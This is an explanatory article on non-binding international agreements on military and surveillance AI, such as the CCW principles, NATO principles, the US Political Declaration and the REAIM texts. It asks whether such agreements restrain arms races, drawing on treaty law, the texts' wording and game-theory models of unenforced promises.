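# Non-binding international agreements on military and surveillance AI, and whether they restrain arms races

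## Basic ideas about non-binding agreements and arms races

On 5 February 2026, at a summit on military artificial intelligence in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 attending states endorsed a document on how armed forces should develop and use AI, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The United States and China did not endorse it. The summit was part of a series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) that began in The Hague in 2023, and REAIM (2026) published the document as *Pathways to Action*. Like almost all the declarations, principles and codes that governments have issued on military AI and surveillance technology since 2019, the document is not legally binding. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) describes international responses to AI in general as "overwhelmingly non-binding".

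The question is whether unenforceable promises restrain competition between armed states, especially when the strongest states do not make them. A non-binding agreement might change how armies test, supervise and use AI, and it might also slow the rate at which rivals acquire it. People often merge these two effects, but evidence that an agreement changes how armies use AI is not evidence that it slows acquisition.

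### Soft law and treaties

Soft law means written international commitments that states accept politically but that create no legal obligation. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty, by contrast, as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever it is called. Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. Many treaties take effect for a state only on ratification, the formal act by which the state accepts the treaty's legal force, usually after a domestic procedure (for a treaty in the American constitutional sense, a two-thirds vote of the Senate). A state that has signed but not ratified must still avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

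A state endorses a non-binding text by publicly stating its support. Endorsement needs no ratification, and a government can drop it without legal consequence. According to a US submission to the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that works to clarify international law, the president can enter into a non-binding instrument without approval from Congress. If the instrument is important to foreign policy, the administration must send Congress the text afterwards and, with some exceptions, publish it. States can join late just as easily. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsing states. States are also free to decline, and the United States, which had endorsed earlier REAIM texts, broke no law by declining this one.

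What separates the two kinds of text is the intention of the states that adopt them. Labels settle little; in *Somalia v. Kenya* the International Court of Justice looked past the title "memorandum of understanding". Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented the Commission's provisional conclusions on how to tell. An express statement that a text is not legally binding is "normally sufficient", though other clauses can contradict it. Without such a statement, lawyers have to weigh the available indications as a whole. The A Coruña document contains no disclaimer, but in it governments "invite" one another to act, whereas American drafters keep "shall" and "agree" for texts that they intend to bind. (For that reason the United States objects even to the phrase "non-binding agreement". The Commission's drafting committee has kept it.)

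Legal obligations and soft commitments differ most clearly after a breach. According to *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a state that breaks a legal obligation owes reparation, by restitution if possible and otherwise by money or an apology, and the injured state may take proportionate countermeasures, such as withdrawing equivalent trade concessions. When a state breaks a soft commitment, others can criticise it and apply political pressure. Abbott and colleagues leave open whether the difference matters much in practice where no court or similar body has a role, though the care governments take over the wording suggests they think it does.

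The gap between binding and non-binding agreements is narrower in arms control than it looks. Most arms control treaties contain a clause, copied from the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, that lets a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". A state can therefore leave a treaty, just as it can leave a non-binding agreement, but it has to do so openly.

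### Three scales of hardness

Legal force is only one part of how "hard" a commitment is. Abbott and colleagues use three scales, and a text's position on each can vary independently of the others.

| Scale | What it measures | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Whether the commitment creates a legal duty | States expressly deny any intent to create one | An unconditional legal duty |
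| Precision | How clearly the text sets out the required conduct | No one can tell whether a state complies | Clear rules, with only narrow questions of interpretation |
| Delegation | How far a third party interprets and applies the rules | Political bargaining between the states themselves | Courts with binding decisions and direct access for private parties |

Suppose five governments issue a joint statement saying that each will keep one trained operator on duty for every armed drone in flight and publish that operator's log within 30 days of any strike. Precision is high, since anyone with the logs and the flight records could work out whether a government had kept its word. Obligation and delegation are as low as they can be, because the statement creates no legal duties and each government judges its own compliance. Now suppose they replace the statement with a ratified treaty under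 which each party "shall ensure appropriate human supervision" of its drones, again with no outside body to interpret the phrase. Obligation is now much higher, but precision is much lower, and the treaty would not obviously constrain a general more than the statement did.

Real texts are just as mixed. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was explicitly non-binding but moderately precise. Article VI of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is legally binding, yet under it states need only "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. The US–Soviet arms control treaties score high on obligation and precision and low on delegation, so the lack of an outside judge is no peculiarity of soft law. (Delegation is also distinct from verification, which is any means by which one party can check whether another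 is keeping a commitment. Two rivals can inspect each other with no third party in the room.)

None of the scales measures how much a text requires of states. Abbott and colleagues treat content separately, since a non-binding declaration and a treaty could contain identical rules. A precise rule can even restrain people less than a vague one. For example, drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour will slow down for a sign reading "drive slowly" but not for a limit of 55. Vagueness is more dangerous between states than on the road, though, because states have few courts to consult, and the governments that a vague rule should restrain usually interpret it themselves.

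Abbott and colleagues also use "soft" more broadly, for binding treaties that are vague or lack any outside interpreter. These are not soft law in the narrower sense above, but they matter to the argument because commitments can harden over time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was aspirational and imprecise, and states later turned much of it into a binding covenant. Supporters of soft law on AI can cite that example, though there is no guarantee that a given text will follow the same path.

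### Arms races and the security dilemma

An arms race exists when two or more rivals build up military capability faster than they otherwise would because each is reacting to the other. That cause is hard to establish. Two neighbours that both buy armed drones may be racing, or they may both be responding to a fall in drone prices or to a war with somebody else, and their budgets would look similar in each case. Sometimes an official says openly that a rival's actions are a reason to build up. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, whose government endorsed the A Coruña text, told Reuters, in remarks carried by Dawn, that "Russia and China are moving very fast", and that this made it urgent both to develop AI and to keep working on its responsible use. Brekelmans called the position of governments a "prisoner's dilemma", a situation in which each side gains by not holding back, but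 both end up worse off than if both had held back.

One common explanation of arms races is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to defend itself make others feel less safe and prompt them to arm. For example, state A might install an AI-guided air-defence network purely to shoot down incoming missiles. State B, which relies on its missiles to deter an attack by A, would then trust them less and build more. A would see the new missiles and conclude that its fears were right.

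If two sides are racing because each fears the other's intentions, credible reassurance should slow the race, and even a non-binding agreement might help by giving each side better information about what the other intends. If one side wants to dominate the other, reassurance will not change its plans, and the cautious side has good reason to keep arming. How much non-binding agreements can restrain a race therefore depends partly on which description fits the major powers, and partly on whether a promise that is so easy to make can reassure anybody.

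### Limits on conduct and limits on acquisition

Limits on conduct govern how a state tests, supervises or uses a capability, while limits on acquisition govern how much of it the state may develop, buy or deploy, or how fast. The invented drone statement limits only conduct. A government could comply fully while going from 50 drones to 5,000, as long as it trained enough operators. The A Coruña document is of the same type, since the recommendations REAIM published cover matters such as testing, training, legal review and voluntary information-sharing, and set no ceiling on quantity.

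So an agreement could fully succeed in limiting conduct without affecting an arms race. It could even speed one up, since commanders will want more of a system that has passed demanding tests and that they have learned to trust. It could also slow a race indirectly, because testing takes time, operators cost money, and a rival that knows more about an opponent's safeguards may worry less. But a state in a hurry can pay to overcome most of these obstacles. Limiting conduct and limiting a race are harder to separate in the case of outright bans, because a state that truly gives up all use of a weapon has little reason to buy it.

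### The technologies

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A standard example is a munition that circles over an area until its software recognises a radar and then dives on it. States have argued over the definition for years in a Geneva expert group that decides by consensus under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes the current disputes. India, Japan and Singapore want to cover only systems that identify, select and engage a target, because looser wording could include guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, among others, answer that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word could narrow the group's work too much. The wording matters because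 it helps decide which weapons a future instrument would cover. Support is growing for a two-tier scheme, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restrict the rest. The prohibition would come close to a limit on acquisition, while the restrictions would mostly limit conduct.

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a human who formally decides. It might combine drone video, intercepted calls and satellite images into a ranked list of buildings to strike. An officer who has twenty seconds for each recommendation and no way to check it exercises little judgement, and the outcome may differ little from that of an autonomous weapon. Bruun and colleagues summarise the UN secretary-general's 2025 report on military AI, which lists shorter time for targeting decisions among the dangers. Many contributors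 to that report thought the risks were especially serious where AI supports decisions to use force.

AI surveillance is the use of AI to identify, track or analyse people at scale. Face-recognition software converts a face in a camera image into a set of numbers and compares it with the sets in a database. Other programs transcribe phone calls or search millions of messages for chosen topics. The main change is that surveillance takes less labour. A police force could always follow one suspect, but with enough cameras and software it can follow much of a city. Commercial spyware, privately sold software that secretly extracts data from phones or computers, need not contain any AI but raises many of the same concerns. Rivalry between states is a weaker influence on surveillance than on weapons, because governments use much of this technology on people inside their own borders, which does not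 threaten a neighbour as a missile battery does. Espionage abroad is an exception.

Software is much harder to count than missiles. Missiles are large, they come from a limited number of factories, and satellites can photograph many of the silos and launchers that hold them. A technician can copy a targeting program to a thousand drones overnight, and the drones look the same afterwards. A software update could make a remotely piloted aircraft autonomous, and another could reverse the change before an inspector arrived. The inspector would need to examine the code, which few armies would allow, since a rival who understood it might learn how to defeat the weapon. Many AI techniques also have both civilian and military uses. Partly for that reason, Matthijs Maas, whose book on AI governance Chesterman reviews, is sceptical of banning techniques and would focus on capabilities instead.

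States could count drones, launchers and large data centres, but an inspector would learn little from the count about what the software does. Limits on conduct are not easy to verify either, because an officer who weighs a recommendation may leave the same record as one who approves it without thought.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether soft law restrains any of this, and each has a characteristic weakness.

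- The wording of the texts shows what states promised. It cannot show whether anyone acted on the promise.
- Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can identify the conditions under which an unenforced promise would hold. The answers depend on assumed payoffs, and nobody can measure directly what a government hopes to gain or fears to lose.
- Earlier non-binding arms agreements have real outcomes, some of them decades long. There are few close parallels, though, and states may have accepted only the limits that they would have kept anyway.
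- Endorsements and UN votes are public and easy to count. They are also cheap, so they reveal more about a government's diplomatic position than about its military plans.
- State conduct (budgets, purchases, doctrine, use in war) comes closest to the question. Much of it is secret, and no one can observe the same state in a world without the text. Abbott and colleagues note a related difficulty: states follow rules for many reasons other than legal status, among them reciprocity and reputation, which makes the effect of the rule itself hard to isolate.
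- In surveys and experiments, researchers can change the promise and hold the rest of the scenario fixed. But the participants are answering questions about an imaginary rival, and they lose nothing if they misjudge it.

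## What the military declarations commit states to

### Early principles from the CCW and NATO

In November 2019, at a meeting attended by China, Russia and the United States, the parties to the CCW endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons and annexed them to the CCW's *Final report* (2019). Most restate existing law or ordinary good practice. International humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, since accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Developers should assess risks and consider how to guard against hacking and proliferation.

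Principle (e) comes closest to regulating acquisition. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. But the drafters took this wording almost unchanged from Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and tied it to obligations that states already had. The review also covers only the type of weapon, so once a state's lawyers approve a new munition, the principle doesn't limit how many the state can buy.

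The last three principles concern policymaking more than the weapons: policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human or hamper its peaceful uses, and the CCW is an appropriate place to discuss it. The parties affirmed all eleven principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so a government could accept them and still oppose every new rule.

NATO members used firmer language in 2021. They "commit to ensuring" that the AI applications they develop or consider deploying will follow six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability (roughly, that operators can shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways) and bias mitigation. These are close to principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020. One stated purpose of NATO's principles is to help allied forces operate together, so they were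 partly a means of getting AI into service across the alliance.

That purpose is plainer in the 2024 revision, where NATO keeps the six principles and sets out to "accelerate and mainstream AI adoption". The allies also want "measurable steps" to integrate AI into their forces through the alliance's defence planning. The strategy therefore contains both limits on conduct and a plan for faster acquisition, and the two don't conflict.

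### The Political Declaration

The United States presented a first version of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at the Hague summit in February 2023 and a final version that November. The final version contains ten measures, lettered A to J, that states "should" implement for all "military AI capabilities", a term that covers payroll software as well as weapons. Steene and Jenks (2023), in a commentary that shares the declaration's title, went through it measure by measure. (Steene, a Pentagon official, had helped to develop it.) Measure A is a general instruction that armed forces adopt and implement the principles. The others are more specific:

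- Legal review (B). States take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to keep their use of AI within their existing obligations. Steene and Jenks count training in the law of war as another such step, so a state could apparently comply without a formal review.
- Senior oversight (C). Senior officials oversee the development and deployment of systems with "high-consequence applications". The American model is a Pentagon directive under which senior officials review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.
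- Bias and care (D and E). States minimise "unintended" bias, and relevant personnel exercise "appropriate care". The first qualifier leaves room for deliberate bias, for example in promotion software that favours air-defence officers because the army is short of them.
- Auditable methods (F). A state's own defence personnel can inspect the data, design procedures and documentation behind a system. Steene and Jenks are explicit that outsiders need not be able to.
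- Training (G). Operators, and the commanders who approve a system's use, understand its limits well enough to resist automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendations without thought.
- Defined uses (H). Each system has an explicit purpose, and engineers design it for that purpose. Testers can't do much with a system whose purpose nobody has written down.
- Testing (I). Testing is "appropriate and rigorous" and continues throughout a system's life. If a system keeps learning after deployment, the state checks that its safety features have not degraded.
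- Safeguards (J). States guard against failures, for example by being able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The declaration then lists six things that endorsing states "will" do: implement the measures, publicise their commitment and release "appropriate information" about implementation, support other efforts, keep talking to each other, refine the measures, and promote them to other countries. "Will" is stronger than "should", but Steene and Jenks stress that the declaration adds no obligations under international law. The promise to release information is the only reporting provision, and each state decides what information is appropriate.

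Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduced the twelve points of the February version. Comparing them with the November text shows what changed during the negotiations.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful use | "Effective steps" so that forces use AI "only" in line with the law | "Appropriate steps", without "only" |
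| Nuclear weapons | Humans keep control of decisions on use | No clause |
| Senior oversight | Covers "all" high-consequence systems | No "all", but officials must oversee "effectively and appropriately" |
| Principles | States adopt, publish and implement them | States adopt and implement them |
| Appropriate care | Includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | No mention of human judgment in this measure |
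| Audit | Methods are auditable | Methods are auditable by the state's own defence personnel |
| Shutdown | Engineers build in the ability to disengage or deactivate | Disengaging or deactivating is one example of a safeguard |
| Exports | States discuss how to apply the practices to exports | No mention |

Most of the changes loosen the text, though a few tighten it (the reference to automation bias is new). The loosening may have been meant to win wider support. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, reports that no endorsing states had been announced when it went to press that autumn. On 1 November the vice president announced 32. The dropped export clause matters most for arms races, because exports are one way other countries acquire AI weapons, but it only asked states to discuss the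 subject.

### The REAIM texts

At the Hague summit, governments also agreed the Call to Action, which REAIM (2023) published in 25 short paragraphs. In most of them the governments "recognise", "stress" or "invite". They will "work to ensure" that humans remain responsible for decisions, and they invite each other to develop national strategies and share lessons. Paragraph 8 warns that adopting AI too early, without enough testing, may cause inadvertent harm. Although the text is about responsibility, the paragraph also warns that failing to adopt AI in time "may result in a military disadvantage", which is the standard reason for joining an arms race.

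The Seoul summit's 20-paragraph Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) is more definite about human responsibility. Its supporters acknowledge that people need to keep "appropriate human involvement", including measures on judgement and control over the use of force. They also list an arms race among the risks of military AI. No other paragraph addresses that risk directly, although in paragraph 11 they encourage confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding between states, such as sharing policies or opening a crisis line. In paragraph 12 they stress that work on responsible AI does "not hamper" research, development and experimentation. Under paragraph 6, states should keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful capabilities, which limits acquisition by others.

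The Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Weapon Systems followed at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. HCSS's *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky* lists it among the summit's main documents. Human control concerns what a weapon may do without a person, so an army can apply it to a force of any size.

Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* described the Blueprint as giving little detail on how to put its principles into practice. Pathways to Action, the 2026 text from A Coruña, was meant to provide that detail and is much more concrete. Its 21 operative paragraphs fall into four groups.

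The first group (paragraphs 8 to 12) covers law and general practice. States are to uphold applicable law, plan for responsible use from the start and keep people accountable. Decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement. States also anticipate that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking it, and mention artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as possibilities.

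Paragraphs 13 to 21 concern what each state does at home. Under them, operators get a familiarisation phase before they use a system in operations. Testers link each system to the uses they have tested it for, and ministries keep audit trails, report incidents and perhaps appoint a chief responsible AI officer. Paragraphs 22 to 24 cover international work on shared understandings, confidence-building and help for developing countries. The last four paragraphs are about working with industry, academia and civil society.

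All 21 paragraphs depend on one opening phrase, in which governments "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to do what follows. Sorting the paragraphs by their first verb gives this count:

| Kind of verb | Verbs, with paragraph numbers | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Carry something out or secure a result | uphold (8), ensure (10, 13), conduct (16), strengthen (17), maintain (18), identify and adopt (19), undertake (23) | 8 |
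| Build or support something | develop (9, 22), promote (15, 24), encourage (20, 21), participate in and support (25), engage (26) | 8 |
| Acknowledge or weigh something | recognise (11), emphasise (12), consider (14) | 3 |
| Ask others to act | invite (27), call on (28) | 2 |

Eight of the 21 paragraphs open with a verb that describes a fairly definite act, but qualifications make several of these commitments weaker than their verbs suggest. States "conduct" legal reviews "consistent with applicable international legal obligations" and national procedures, so it is unclear whether a state with no such duty needs to do anything new. They "undertake" confidence-building measures "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate". They share information on policies and oversight "where consistent with national security", explore visits to facilities "where feasible", and only consider arrangements for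 communicating in a crisis.

These qualifiers are most common in paragraph 23, where compliance might reveal information to a rival. The domestic paragraphs on training and audit trails have few. Armies understandably do not want to publish their weaknesses, but the qualifiers weaken the commitments that could do most to reassure an opponent.

Later commitments are sometimes weaker than earlier ones. Under the 2019 CCW principles, risk assessments "should be part of" the design, development, testing and deployment of a weapon, whereas states need only "consider" them before deployment under paragraph 14 of the 2026 text.

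### Human control over nuclear weapons

In a 2022 working paper for a review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly promised to keep people involved in, and in control of, every step critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, traced what later happened to that wording.

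The United States included a sentence on keeping human control over the use of nuclear weapons in the February 2023 version of the Political Declaration, but removed it by November. American consultations with allies had suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". The sentence returned in the Seoul Blueprint in September 2024, which four nuclear-armed states (France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States) endorsed. China attended the summit but did not endorse the text, and Just Security reported that its main objection was to the nuclear sentence.

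Two months later, in Lima, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both stressed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China does not seem to reject the principle. The wording may partly explain why China responded differently to the Seoul sentence. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Seoul sentence also covers actions critical to "informing" that decision, which could extend to early-warning software and intelligence analysis. China may also have preferred a bilateral statement to a sentence that three Western nuclear powers had written. Neither explanation has been publicly confirmed.

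The A Coruña text has no such commitment, although an expert commission set up under the REAIM process had recommended a legally binding one in 2025. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) attributes the omission to nuclear-armed states, which would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. Their refusal to support a 2025 UN resolution on AI in nuclear command systems is consistent with that explanation. The four endorsements at Seoul are less consistent with it, unless those governments thought the Seoul sentence would not constrain them.

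States may indeed have given up little by making this promise. A state that keeps it forgoes fully automatic launch, which is a real limit on what it may build. But Su and colleagues point out that states have not settled how much human control they mean. A president who has six minutes to act on a warning that software has filtered and ranked is still formally in control. Su and colleagues call for clearer red lines on the use of AI in nuclear forces.

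The promise also doesn't cover AI in conventional forces. Su and colleagues describe how AI could improve the guidance of long-range conventional missiles and the tracking of mobile nuclear launchers. A country whose launchers became easier to find might build more of them, or use them earlier in a crisis, even if its rival had kept every promise about human control.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

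Abbott and colleagues' three scales help to compare the texts. The placements below are judgements, and "moderate" means moderate for soft law.

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW guiding principles (2019) | Low. Some principles restate binding law but add nothing to it | Low | None, apart from further talks in the expert group |
| NATO principles (2021, revised 2024) | Low in law, but allies "commit" to them | Low, with standards and assessment templates to follow | Low, but the highest here: a review board helps allies apply them |
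| REAIM Call to Action (2023) | Very low | Very low | None |
| Political Declaration (November 2023) | Low. Ten measures with "should", six commitments with "will" | Moderate | None, apart from talks among endorsing states |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action (2024) | Very low | Low, except on nuclear weapons | None |
| REAIM Pathways to Action (2026) | Very low. An invitation | Moderate on domestic practice, low on information-sharing | None |

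NATO's board is the only standing body in the table whose job is to put a set of principles into practice. When NATO (2022) set it up, it described the board as a forum for allies and a focal point for its work on responsible AI, which is a much weaker role than a court's.

The table also shows that the commitments have gained more in precision than in obligation. An officer could turn Pathways to Action into a reasonable checklist for a procurement office, which would be almost impossible with the Call to Action. But a foreign government would still struggle to show that a state had broken Pathways to Action, because words such as "appropriate" let each state set its own standard.

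### What a state could do while complying fully

None of the six texts in the table limits how many AI weapons a state may hold, how much it may spend on them, how fast it may field them or how capable they may become. None provides for outside inspection or penalties. CCW parties submit national reports on compliance, but those reports cover the convention and its protocols, which do not include the guiding principles.

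An example shows how much discretion this leaves states. Suppose a government that has endorsed both the Political Declaration and Pathways to Action wants software that finds artillery in drone video and recommends targets to brigade commanders. The ministry first records that the software is intended to identify howitzers in open country by day. Its lawyers review the plan, and a deputy minister approves development. In tests on 10,000 images that contain no guns, the software mistakes farm machinery for a howitzer in 400. Engineers retrain it until it makes this mistake in 50, and the deputy minister then approves fielding.

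Officers spend three weeks practising, partly on recordings in which the program is wrong. The system logs every recommendation and every human decision, the ministry's own auditors can inspect the code and training data, and a commander can switch it off. The government publishes a four-page summary of its safeguards but withholds the error rates, citing national security. By any fair reading, it has done everything both texts require.

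In the first year the government equips two brigades. A neighbour sees the exercises, worries about its own guns and buys more of them, along with similar software. The government responds by equipping 20 brigades and tripling the budget. It has to train more officers and keep testing, but if the neighbour has been equally careful, the two states are now in an arms race and neither has broken a commitment. The neighbour would also have learned little from the four-page summary about how many systems it faced.

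The texts might constrain the government in one case. If it pressed its officers to approve targets every few seconds, it would be hard to argue that the software was supporting human judgement rather than replacing it. But no text sets a minimum time for a decision, so the government would also judge for itself whether its officers had enough time.

The absence of ceilings is deliberate. Steene and Jenks list preserving states' ability to develop and use military AI responsibly among the Political Declaration's goals. Bonnie Jenkins, then the American under secretary of state for arms control, described the US approach at the Hague summit as "responsible speed". Groups that wanted a treaty objected to this from the start. An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years", saying it would undermine efforts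 towards a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) was milder, describing the declaration as a positive signal that fell short of what the danger required.

Defenders reply that military AI can be made less dangerous without limiting acquisition. CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* quotes Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, who called the declaration "incredibly significant" and thought it could lead in practice to binding agreement on how states develop, test and deploy these systems. More immediately, the measures could help prevent accidental wars. An accident can start a war at any level of armament, for example when an air-defence system misidentifies an airliner near a tense border. Testing, training and a working off switch make this less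 likely, even if both sides keep buying.

This argument is sound but limited, as a hypothetical example shows. If a country has 100 systems, each with a 1% chance of a serious malfunction in a year, it can expect one malfunction a year. Suppose the rules lead to better testing, which cuts the chance to 0.25%, while a race raises the number of systems to 1,000. The country can then expect 2.5 malfunctions a year, which is fewer than the 10 it would expect without the testing but more than it expected before the race.

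A state also benefits from testing its own weapons whatever its rivals do, because it needs them to hit the right targets. Promises to test therefore need less verification than promises to disarm. But a competent army would have done much of the testing anyway, so the declarations probably add most in countries that are buying military AI for the first time and have no procedures of their own.

The claim about escalation is weaker. A US fact sheet that Steene and Jenks quote suggests that AI will give decision-makers better information faster, which "could help avoid unintended escalation". But an army could get that benefit from the technology without following any of the ten measures. Faster information can also make people expect an answer sooner. Of the ten measures, the ability to deactivate a system is probably the best protection against escalation, but it works only if someone notices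 the fault before the other side has responded to it.

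## What game theory says about unenforced promises

A state that breaks one of these declarations faces no legal penalty, so it will keep its word only if restraint suits it. Game theorists study when restraint suits a state by giving each outcome a payoff, a number for how much the state values it. In the two games below, two rival states choose at the same time whether to arm or hold back. The payoffs are invented and are the same for both states.

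| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It arms and its rival holds back | 5 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both arm | 1 | 2 |
| It holds back and its rival arms | 0 | 0 |

### Promises made once

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by arming, whatever its rival does. Arming earns it 5 points rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival arms. Both states therefore arm and get 1 point each, instead of the 3 they would each get if both held back. Exchanging promises of restraint beforehand doesn't change these payoffs. A state that believes its rival's promise has more to gain by arming (2 points instead of 1).

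Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it binds nobody and has no direct effect on payoffs. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give two tests for a statement about what the speaker will do. The statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to follow through once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A promise of restraint in a prisoner's dilemma fails both tests.

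The assurance game gives more reason for hope, because each state likes mutual restraint best and would arm only for fear that the other will. A government might have these preferences if it thought that the weapons were expensive and that an accident could hurt both sides. If mutual restraint is worth 4 to it, arming alone 3, mutual arming 2 and holding back alone 0, its choice depends on p, the probability it gives to its rival holding back. The expected value of holding back is 4p, and that of arming is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so holding back is at least as good when p ≥ 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 60% will therefore arm, even though it would prefer that neither side did. A declaration that raised its estimate to 70% would change its decision, but a rise from 20% to 40% would not, because the estimate would still be below two-thirds.

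The game theorist Robert Aumann challenged this reasoning in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). (A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing its own choice alone; mutual restraint is one in the assurance game.) A state that means to arm gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if the rival arms, so it also wants the rival to believe it will hold back. Since a state has a reason to promise restraint whether or not it means to arm, the rival should learn nothing from the promise. Farrell and Rabin call such a promise self-committing but not self-signalling. They accept Aumann's logic but suspect that talk would still do "a good deal" of good.

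In *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, Charness (1998) tested the point on students in Barcelona, who played for small sums with anonymous partners. One player in each pair sent a written message stating an intended choice, and then both chose. The threshold was two-thirds in one version of the game, as above, and higher in two others. Without messages, players made the cooperative choice 35% of the time. After a cooperative message, senders followed through 94% of the time and receivers cooperated equally often. In the prisoner's dilemma, senders promised cooperation 80% of the time, but about 90% of choices were defections.

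The effect in the assurance game was fragile, though. When senders had to choose before writing the message, and receivers knew it, the rate of cooperation after a cooperative message was 52%, which was not significantly different from the rate without messages. Charness also reports that when Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) let both players send messages at once, cooperative play rose only from 19% to 42%. A government that endorses a declaration when its weapons programmes are already funded resembles the senders who chose before writing, and many endorsements are presumably of this kind.

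An endorsement reveals less when more of the states that plan to arm would also endorse. Suppose a government initially thinks its rival is equally likely to arm or hold back. If 90% of restrained states and 60% of arming states would endorse, an endorsement raises its estimate of restraint to 60% (0.45 ÷ 0.75), which is still too low for it to hold back. If only 30% of arming states would endorse, the estimate rises to 75%. A commitment to let foreign officers observe tests might have that effect, because a state with something to hide would be reluctant to make it. A rival can learn more from a refusal than from an endorsement. With the 90% and 60% figures, a refusal lowers the estimate to 20%. But governments also refuse for other reasons, such as disliking a single clause.

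### Promises made repeatedly

Rival states deal with each other for decades, and a state that expects future dealings has something to lose by cheating. Suppose two such states play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Both hold back until one notices the other cheating, after which both arm for good. The payoff in each round is T = 5 for arming while the rival holds back, R = 3 for mutual restraint, and P = 1 for mutual arming. Let q be the probability that the rival notices cheating before the next round, and let d be the value today of one point in the next round. A low d can mean that a government is impatient or doubts that the arrangement will last.

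A state that always holds back gets R in every round, and the sum R + dR + d²R and so on comes to R/(1 − d). If it cheats once, it gets T immediately. With probability q the rival notices, and the state gets P from then on. With probability 1 − q the rival notices nothing, and the state goes back to R. Holding back is at least as good as cheating if:

R/(1 − d) ≥ T + [qdP + (1 − q)dR]/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and collecting the terms in q gives:

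q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / [d(R − P)]

The threshold is the same for a state that plans to cheat in every round until its rival notices. T − R is the gain from cheating for one round, and R − P is what the state loses in each later round if the agreement collapses. With the payoffs above, both are 2. The table also includes the case where T rises to 7, as it might if a state thought a secret lead in AI would be decisive.

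| Weight on the next round (d) | Detection needed when T = 5 | Detection needed when T = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | Impossible |

If d, the weight a government gives the next round relative to the present one, is 0.8, a one-in-four chance of detecting a violation is enough to sustain restraint. If d is 0.6, the chance has to be about two in three. Satellites might detect missile silos that reliably, but not software. Suppose two states promise that a person will choose every target, and each has a 5% chance per round of noticing if the other's drones start selecting targets autonomously. The promise would then hold only if both governments cared about the next round almost as much as the present one, with d at least 0.95.

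Slow detection has a similar effect. If d is 0.8 over one year, it is 0.64 over two, and a state that takes two years to notice and respond needs a 56% chance of detection in each two-year round, instead of 25% in each one-year round. Vague wording also lowers q, because it makes violations hard to prove.

The formula's assumptions make agreements look easier to sustain than they are. It assumes no false alarms, though a real army could easily mistake a harmless exercise for cheating, and each such mistake makes restraint less rewarding. It also assumes that the response to detected cheating is certain and permanent. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations by its opponents because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If a government notices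 half of all violations and responds to half of those, the effective q is only 0.25.

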